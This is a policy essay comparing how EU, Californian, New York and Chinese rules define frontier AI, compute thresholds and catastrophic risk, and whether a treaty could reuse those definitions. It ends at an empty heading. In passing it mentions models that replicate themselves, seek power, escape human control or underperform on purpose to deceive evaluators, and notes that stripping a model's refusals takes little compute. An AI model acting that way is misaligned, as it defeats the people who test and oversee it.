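# Domestic legal definitions of frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and whether a treaty could use them

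## The four sets of rules and the argument drawn from them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union, California, New York and China have all written rules that reach these models. Their drafters had to answer in legal language several questions that researchers still dispute: which models count as advanced, what makes an ability dangerous, how much harm amounts to a catastrophe, and which incidents a company must report to the authorities.

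People now cite those texts in a debate about whether states could agree on a treaty. Some doubt that a treaty is possible because, they say, nobody can define dangerous AI. The bluntest reply is that legislatures have already defined it, in statutes that carry fines, so the obstacle must be something else, presumably politics.

The argument is milder in print. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning flat prohibitions on certain uses and behaviours of AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* connects that demand to domestic law. The article, by civil-society authors, appeared on OECD.AI, a policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It lists the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and China's rules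 among the places where red lines are taking shape, and says an international agreement can build on such foundations. It also acknowledges that the existing efforts are "not always supported by clear definitions", and names precise definition as the first of two challenges still to meet.

The EU provisions on their list ban particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, and a workable ban on social scoring is little evidence that anyone can define a dangerous model. They also group the RAISE Act with state bills that prohibit things like unlawful deepfakes and the manipulation of children, but the Act as it now stands requires developers to publish and report information and contains no such prohibitions.

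Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta draw a more pessimistic lesson in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They compare nine state bills, codes and voluntary frameworks and find wide agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and reduce them. They find much less agreement on which models and risks these procedures should cover. Disputes over definitions and scope, they write, have historically been "significant obstacles to legislative action". Their point is about legislation, but it probably applies even more strongly to treaties, because a legislature can outvote a dissenting member, while a treaty conference cannot ordinarily bind a dissenting state.

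The two camps disagree about how much the passage of a law proves. It proves that a majority accepted the wording, but not that the wording sorts real cases correctly or that a rival government would accept it.

### What a legal definition does

A few basic terms come up in all of these laws. Training is the stage at which a developer adjusts the numerical parameters of a model, its weights, by running very large amounts of data through it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as a multiplication. The laws count a running total, as an odometer does. (Engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip, and summaries of these laws sometimes confuse the two.)

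A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other people can adapt. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as enacted, defines it as a model that the developer trained "on a broad data set", designed for "generality of output", and made adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Legislators care about what such a model can do, especially whether it can do great damage. That is hard to observe directly, so they use proxies that are easy to measure, mainly training compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. An explanatory recital in the EU AI Act requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model above the EU's compute threshold "shall be presumed to have high impact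 capabilities". California's law instead defines a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, without any presumption about its capabilities.

A statutory definition determines who owes a duty. In California, a company that trains a foundation model using more compute than the legal threshold is a frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about certain incidents. If the company and its affiliates also earned enough revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it handles catastrophic risk. A company just under the compute threshold has none of these duties, however dangerous its model is.

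The definitions also depend on one another. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" in its definitions of a frontier AI framework and a critical safety incident, and in its ban on materially false statements. Any vagueness in that term therefore affects all three duties.

### Four tests of definability

Whether a term is "definable" can mean several things, and the argument from domestic law tends to run them together. Here a legal term counts as definable if it passes four tests:

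1. Different readers, given the same cases, sort them the same way.
2. Somebody can measure the facts on which the sorting depends.
3. The term catches what its drafters meant it to catch, and little else.
4. Other parties to an agreement would accept the wording.

Traffic law shows how a rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a country wants to stop dangerous driving and sets a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. Two police officers will agree that a car doing 112 is over the limit, and a radar gun can measure its speed. But the limit does badly on the third test, because it catches a careful driver on an empty motorway and misses a driver doing 85 on black ice. A ban on "reckless driving" would target what the legislature cares about, but juries would disagree about a tired driver who overtakes in the rain, and no instrument measures recklessness.

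Wording can pass the fourth test because it fails the first, and such wording is of little use in a treaty. Neighbouring countries might negotiate for years over the number but quickly agree on "reckless driving", because each could go on reading the phrase as it pleased.

Compute thresholds in AI law are fixed numbers, so applying them takes little judgment. Deciding whether a risk is "catastrophic" takes more judgment, although California's definition includes a casualty count and a dollar figure.

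The OECD.AI paper applies a standard close to the first two tests. It says a red line has to be precise enough for someone to test whether a system will cross it. It suggests setting one boundary where behaviour is clearly acceptable and another where it is clearly not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. According to the paper, autonomous self-replication, where an AI system copies itself without human approval, looks tractable because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" looks much harder. The paper tentatively defines it as an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An agent whose user has told it to rent more cloud servers would seem to fit that description, so the wording probably fails the third test. Readers would also disagree about what "substantially" means.

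Experts who tried to draft such lines had similar trouble. In December 2025 The Future Society, a nonprofit that helped launch the Global Call, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, its account of the session, records a dispute over what should count as "material" manipulation and how anyone would prove that an AI system caused a given psychological harm. On AI systems that help to improve other AI systems, participants noted that the process is continuous and already under way, so any limit would look arbitrary. They also named obstacles that drafting cannot remove, including national security exemptions and the rivalry between the United States and China. These obstacles would remain even if the argument from domestic law succeeded completely.

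California's legislators seem to have had comparable tests in mind. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also consider thresholds in international standards. The review covers only those three terms, so it leaves out "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which a treaty about danger would most need.

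### The rules as they stand

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. China's row combines a binding regulation on generative AI services with a government framework that contains only recommendations.

| Rules | Dates | Legal force | Main terms defined | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 1, 2024, with duties phased in; amended July 2026 | Regulation binding across the EU | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk; high-impact capabilities; serious incident | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
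| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | State statute with civil penalties | Frontier model; catastrophic risk; critical safety incident | Publish transparency reports and report incidents; large frontier developers also publish and follow a framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | State statute with civil penalties | California's terms, in nearly the same words | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports and an ownership filing for large frontier developers |
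| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023; AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued September 2024 | Measures binding; Framework advisory | Prohibited content; categories of high-risk application | Show that models will not produce prohibited content; the Framework recommends avoiding or strictly controlling high-risk uses |

The "Digital Omnibus", the EU's July 2026 amendment to its AI Act, delays the duties on many "high-risk" AI systems, adds prohibited practices and gives the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act classifies systems as "high-risk" based mainly on what they are for, such as screening job applicants. Powerful models with systemic risk are a separate category.

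The two American statutes currently reflect only the views of California and New York, which cannot sign a treaty. The federal government can, but it has no equivalent statute and has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS recounts. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws altogether. In June 2026, however, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a bipartisan discussion draft based on the same core measures as the state laws, though it would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

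### One drafting solution, enacted twice

California and New York did not arrive at their shared definitions independently. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used its own terms. Its key term was "critical harm", which had a higher casualty threshold than California's equivalent. Its definition of a frontier model included a minimum training cost and covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models that a developer trains to imitate a larger one. The act prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

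Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that kept a few New York provisions and took most of the rest from California. They dropped the training-cost test, the clause on distilled models and the prohibition on release. Hochul presented the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" in a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

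*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026) describes New York's new definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's. Even the opening findings borrow from California's. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI, as California's findings do. The two laws differ mostly in administration. New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also exempts universities doing academic research and gives its regulator power to write further rules.

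The two states therefore count as one drafting solution on the question of definability. If they had arrived at similar wording independently, that would have been evidence that the wording fits the problem. New York's legislators instead first described the danger differently, then gave up their description for the sake of a common standard, which is, if anything, evidence against the fit. Their decision is relevant to the fourth test, because a second government accepted wording it had not written. But this was an easy case, since the two states share a language, a legal tradition and the same few regulated companies. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which repeats the core definitions, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

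This is roughly what the experts in London had recommended when they proposed model laws that each jurisdiction could adapt, which they considered more practical than waiting for a treaty. It shows that the approach works inside one country, but it is less clear how well it works across borders, because even the EU's text is not wholly independent of the American ones. CSIS traces the compute threshold in most of the state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark. Some of the same people were also involved on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly backed California's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, and after the governor vetoed it he chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for these models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford held a post in the EU process and co-wrote the expert report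 behind SB 53. Even so, Caroli and Mehta, who compared nine frameworks, none of them Chinese, judge the EU and the United States "fundamentally distant" on what frontier AI is and which risks it brings.

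## Defining the model by training compute and company size

California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations of training compute, while the EU sets its threshold at 10^25, so a model can be in the EU's top tier but outside both state laws. Other definitions depend on the compute threshold. In California, for example, an event is a critical safety incident only if it involves a frontier model.

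### The thresholds

SB 53 covers only foundation models, so it excludes a chess program however much compute went into it. A foundation model is a frontier model if its total training compute is above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The word "integer" is presumably there to stop developers from staying under the threshold by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers.

The total includes the original training run and, in AGORA's copy of the statute, "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because these later stages count, a model that starts below the threshold can cross it after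 release.

A company that "has used, or intends to use" that much compute becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, so the law can cover it before it has a finished model.

The revenue test separates large frontier developers from the rest but does not change which models the law covers. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory inside a large conglomerate therefore counts as large, while a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing does not. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford the paperwork, though it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

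The EU has no revenue test for its top tier, but it has two compute thresholds. The lower one determines whether a model counts as a general-purpose AI model, which brings basic duties on documentation and copyright. The AI Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and gives no number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its reference models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. It then checked the new figure against eight models of very roughly a billion parameters,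 whose training had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Under the guidelines, the 10^23 FLOP threshold is only "indicative". A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

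The upper line, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and must give its compute estimate to two significant figures. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot win by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards a risk that a company has mitigated as one that still needs managing. (The Commission can also designate a model below the line on the strength of its capabilities or impact, a power that belongs with the definitions of capability.)

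California doesn't let developers make this argument. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it is mediocre. This makes California's rule more predictable, while the EU's rule lets regulators correct some mistakes but requires them to judge case by case.

### A worked example

The Commission's guidelines include a formula that anyone can check by hand. It applies to dense language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text:

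C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

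Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. Meta's model is almost four times over the EU's upper line and at 38% of California's. To bring a model of this size to California's line, Meta would have needed

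10^26 ÷ (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 41 trillion tokens,

or about 2.6 times as many as it used. The same model would have crossed the EU's line after about 4.1 trillion tokens.

Under the guidelines, a developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. For one Nvidia H100 chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on a cluster of 100,000 chips. A company has to book that much capacity well ahead, which is why the AI Act's drafters thought developers would know before the end of training whether they would cross the threshold.

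Training compute is hard to measure precisely, and the Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. SB 53 specifies neither a method nor a margin of error.

### What goes into the total

The formula works well for a single training run on a fixed body of text, but much of what developers now do to improve a model doesn't fit that description. The EU's guidelines cover many of these other cases, while California's statute mentions only a few. The table compares what counts toward the EU's 10^25 threshold and California's 10^26 threshold.

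| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
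| Training a separate model to score answers | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants the developer to count the computation used to generate all 100, because the developer could not have picked the ten without the rest. The Commission excludes synthetic data that anyone can download, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

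Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model generates many attempts, and the developer discards most of them after scoring them. California's statute explicitly includes reinforcement learning but does not say whether to count only the operations that update the weights or also those that generate the attempts. The EU's general rule counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which suggests that both belong in the total.

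Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then 5 × 10^24 to train a small model to imitate it. The small model may have much of the large one's ability. Under the guidelines, the small model's total includes its own training and the compute used to generate any private training data, but not the 3 × 10^26 used to train the large model. California's total probably excludes the large model's training compute too, since training a new and smaller model is not obviously a "modification" of the old one. The gap matters less when one company owns both models, because the large model already makes it a frontier developer, than when a company trains its model on a rival's outputs and may have no obligations under these rules.

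In the EU, further work by the original developer counts as part of the same model, and its compute is added to the same total. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.2 trillion extra tokens. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

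The Commission made the threshold relative because the same change takes more compute on a bigger model. It concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold. Setting it at one-third assumes that only a large modification can change a model's risk significantly. That is doubtful, because removing a model's trained refusals takes only a tiny fraction of the threshold amount. The Commission probably intended the threshold to keep thousands of small businesses out of the rules, as it does.

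California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude a company that downloads a very large model and adjusts it slightly. The definition of a frontier model could be read to cover that company, because it includes compute from the original training run in the total. A court may eventually have to reconcile the two definitions.

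These differences in counting don't matter for a model at five times the threshold, because no plausible method would put it below. Near the threshold, two competent engineers with the same records could report totals on opposite sides of it. The compute threshold therefore passes the first test of definability, that readers classify cases the same way, for most models but not all.

### Who can check the count

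The developer knows its model's total training compute better than anyone else. In the EU, it must record the assumptions behind its estimate, and the Commission can demand information and run its own evaluations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's transparency report covers the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but it does not have to state the training compute. The state could presumably obtain the figure in an enforcement case, but the public has no right to it, so an outsider who suspects that a company has passed the compute threshold has to estimate.

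Epoch AI's attempt to identify models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP shows how difficult this is. Its list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models that it believes used that much compute, and it names another 22 that it could not rule out. It rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33, none of which comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

When developers have published too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch often infers it from a model's scores on standard tests. It tested this method by hiding the true figures for models whose compute it knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, so the method wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. Epoch does not use this method for "reasoning" models such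 as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation when answering and so may not show the usual relation between training compute and scores.

An average error of 2.2 is small enough to tell a model at 10^24 from one at 10^26, but too large to tell whether a model near a threshold is above or below it, and several important models are near one. Epoch thinks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes California's threshold. Developers can measure the compute they use, but outsiders, including foreign governments, mostly cannot.

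### How many models and companies the lines cover

This helps explain why published counts of covered models differ so much. Using Epoch's data, CSIS counted three models over 10^26 in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. It therefore concluded that California's rule would in practice reach two companies, xAI and OpenAI.

*What is California's AI safety law?*, a Brookings commentary, estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model meets the threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if no model came near the threshold, the law would cover only companies that had already begun far larger runs. The second claim is also wrong on the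 available evidence. Epoch estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and it rates that estimate as high-precision.

The CSIS figure has a different weakness, in that it probably counts only models whose compute outsiders feel able to estimate. All three of its models came out in 2025, and none is from Anthropic or Google. It omits Anthropic's Mythos, although the same report describes how that model's restricted release in April 2026 alarmed the White House. The compute estimates also change. Epoch's 2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold, but a year later CSIS put the same model above it.

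CSIS also includes the revenue test in the definition of a covered model, which is wrong because smaller frontier developers have duties under SB 53 too. It gives January 2027 as the date when the law starts to apply, but the law is already in force.

Forecasts suggest much larger numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central projection of about 30 notable models over 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Epoch counts a model as notable if, for instance, it is state of the art, widely used or highly cited. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected between 103 and 306 models over the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

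CSIS's count of three models in May 2026 looks low even against Epoch's conservative scenario. Either the growth of training runs slowed sharply or developers stopped publishing enough information for anyone to count them. The gaps in the CSIS list suggest the second. Brookings' range of five to eight companies is probably a more accurate count of firms, because it starts from who has the money and hardware to train at this scale, but it is still a guess about the same undisclosed information.

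### What drafters tried and dropped

Legislators knew that compute alone was a crude test, and several added a second. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. It set lower thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning one of those models. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 used the same two tests for its main category, according to CSIS.

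A cost test is appealing because it guarantees that the law reaches only companies with a great deal of money. But cost depends on chip prices, discounts and accounting choices, and it falls as hardware improves. Epoch inferred from a remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions" of dollars that its training took about 3.4 × 10^25 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^26 would have cost very roughly $100 million in early 2025, so the cost test would at first have exempted few models over the compute line. As prices fell, it would have exempted more and more of them. New York removed its cost test when it adopted California's definition.

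New York's clause on distilled models applied if the compute for the smaller model cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the clause was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew attention in January 2025 because it seemed so cheap. The clause covered only distillation, so a developer that reached the same result another way would have escaped it. CSIS suggests that this is why New York's legislators dropped it. The final law has no special rule for unusually capable small models.

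Michigan's H.B. 4668, still at an early stage when CSIS wrote, uses spending thresholds instead of compute. It would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on a model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous 12 months. This takes into account that a cheap final run can depend on hundreds of expensive experiments, but it brings back the problems of measuring cost.

California added a revenue test to SB 53 late in the drafting. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an amendment that added a $100 million threshold to the definition of a large developer, to avoid burdening start-ups. The enacted threshold is $500 million. Another Assembly analysis, from September 2025, describes a more important change. The legislature removed text that would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, and instead required an annual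 report from the Department of Technology. CSIS quotes a weaker provision, also dropped, under which the Attorney General would have reported to the legislature if smaller or less advanced developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Bringing those developers under the law would still have required new legislation. The enacted law retains an introductory finding that such developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

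### A stand-in for danger that ages

American drafters took the 10^26 threshold from the 2023 executive order. It was not based on any finding about danger, and SB 53's findings do not explain it. The Commission explained how it chose 10^23, but it was using that threshold to identify generality. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and capability is only part of what makes a model dangerous. Epoch's list of models over 10^25 includes OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo, which generate video. If those estimates are right, the EU's rule presumes that these video generators have high-impact capabilities unless their developers can show otherwise.

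The proxy also gets worse over time for two reasons. The first is that training runs grow. Epoch estimated that the compute used in the largest run increases by a factor of 4.6 each year. Grok 3 was already at 4.6 times California's threshold seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and if that trend continued, the largest run of early 2027 would be at about 100 times the threshold. Epoch's central projection is that 235 notable models will exceed 10^26 by 2030, but that only 11 of the notable models published that year will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Most models that met the statutory definition of "frontier model" would then be far behind the largest ones.

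The second is that developers learn to get more from the same compute. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, was trained with less compute than the EU's threshold but performed like a model trained with about twice as much, which would have put it over the threshold. Epoch's method therefore overestimated its training compute. Newsom made this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold as SB 1047.

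His decision is defensible. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report, so covering some harmless models adds little burden, and in 2025 the companies with the largest training runs were also the most likely to meet new dangers first. Brookings notes that critics expect some companies to respond to such a clear line by stopping just short of 10^26 operations or arranging their affairs to stay under $500 million. The omission of small but capable models is a more serious problem, and raising the threshold to keep up with the frontier would make it worse.

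The laws set fixed numbers and a procedure for changing them. A threshold defined relative to the largest current training run would go out of date more slowly, but a developer would need to know about its competitors' secret runs to tell whether it was covered, and its status could change even if it did nothing.

### How the lines can move

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also add other indicators, such as scores on standard tests, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The 10^23 threshold is easier to change because it exists only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise itself.

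Neither number changed in the first half of 2026. The European Commission's explanatory page still listed both in April, and CSIS's comparison, which covers developments through June, uses the same figures. The main changes in July's amendment to the AI Act concerned other matters.

California's procedure is slower. For its first review, due by January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology took public comments until June 1, 2026. In August, the State of California's register of agency reports showed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only recommend changes, and changing the number requires a new statute. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

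The terms of the review are also narrow. The department is to keep "frontier model" aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and "large frontier developer" aimed at "well-resourced" companies. Neither aim concerns danger. A department that followed them closely would probably raise the compute threshold, which would exclude older models and any small ones that had become dangerous. The department must also align the definitions with any in federal law, where consistent with the purposes of SB 53, so a future act of Congress could determine them.

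External verifiability is the most demanding of the criteria to be considered, and the present definitions do poorly on it. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue, but a private company need not publish its accounts. For training compute, outsiders have estimates such as Epoch's. The simplest improvement would be to require developers to state their training compute in the transparency report. Whistleblowers, chip suppliers and rival companies could then contradict a specific figure, though disclosure would not prove the figure true.

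Meanwhile, the question of which companies to cover has reopened. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, lists it among the design choices California still faces in carrying out SB 53. Eight days later, Newsom's office released expert recommendations for a much stricter regime. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", independent testing throughout training, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. Taken literally, "all" would remove the compute and revenue tests from the baseline standards. Legislators would then have to decide whether a two-person company adapting a small model needs independent testing, and if it does not, they would need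 another criterion for exempting it.

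## Defining dangerous capabilities

A law could define its scope by what a model can do instead of by compute or revenue. For example, a legislature could try to cover any model that can help a novice make a nerve agent, regardless of who trained it or how much hardware they used. Neither the EU nor California does this. The EU defines capability by comparing models with one another. California's legislators drafted a list of dangerous capabilities but removed it as a separate definition before the bill passed. Both jurisdictions leave the detailed definitions largely to the companies.

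### The EU's relative definition

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass what has been "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A model therefore qualifies based on how it compares with the most advanced models, and the definition does not refer to weapons, cyberattacks or any particular level of skill.

A relative definition adjusts as the field advances, which a fixed compute threshold can't do, but it can also stop covering a model that is still dangerous. Suppose that a model released in 2025 could guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, and that by 2027 the best models could do far more. The older model would be just as dangerous as before, but it would no longer match the most advanced models, so on a literal reading it would no longer have high-impact capabilities. In practice the compute presumption would probably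 keep it in the top tier, and would then be a better guide to the model's danger than the definition it stands in for.

The EU AI Act addresses danger through a separate term, "systemic risk". The Act's definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 51*, is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". This definition covers almost any serious harm, but it doesn't specify which abilities engineers should test for.

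Besides the compute presumption, a model can enter the top tier in two ways. One is to have high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", in the wording given by RGPD's *Article 51*. The Act names no benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) and no passing score. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*, developers must notify the Commission when a model meets either this condition or the compute threshold. In principle, this covers a small distilled model that performs like a large one. But its developer would first have to conclude that the model matches the frontier, and the developer has little incentive to investigate thoroughly.

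The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or related figures such as cost and energy use), and the kinds of input and output. It also lists results on benchmarks and evaluations, reach among business users, and the number of registered end users.

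Only the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations directly concerns how well a model performs. The others mostly describe how the developer built the model or how many people use it. The Annex doesn't weight the criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment". This helps the Commission deal with unusual cases, such as a model of modest ability with an enormous number of users. But two regulators could also apply the same list to the same model and disagree without either being wrong, so designation does badly on the first test of definability.

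Developers can contest a classification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists benchmark results and scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from training compute) as examples of evidence they can offer. A developer can request a reassessment six months after designation, and again six months later if the first request fails. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons", according to the Act's text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A developer might argue that competitors had overtaken its model. If the Commission accepted that argument, it would remove the model from the top tier even though the model's capabilities had not changed.

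The Commission could presumably use a delegated act to add a specific test to the Annex, such as a test of virology skills. That would bring the EU much closer to a definition of dangerous capability, although someone would still have to choose the score that counts as dangerous.

### Four named risks

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

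The Code describes the weapons and cyber risks partly in terms of lowering barriers for malicious actors, which comes closer to defining a dangerous capability than anything in the Act. It doesn't specify how much the barriers must be lowered, or for which actors. Signatories set their own risk tiers, usually in terms of capabilities, and explain which levels of risk they consider acceptable.

The Code is stricter about method. According to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, signatories must evaluate models with high scientific and technical rigour and allow a safety margin for error. They must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming. A company could follow all these rules and still set its threshold too high.

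The four risks also don't match California's list, which includes weapons, certain crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and loss of control, but not manipulation. The London experts disagreed about how to define manipulation, so it is probably one of the harder subjects for a treaty to cover.

### California's deleted definition

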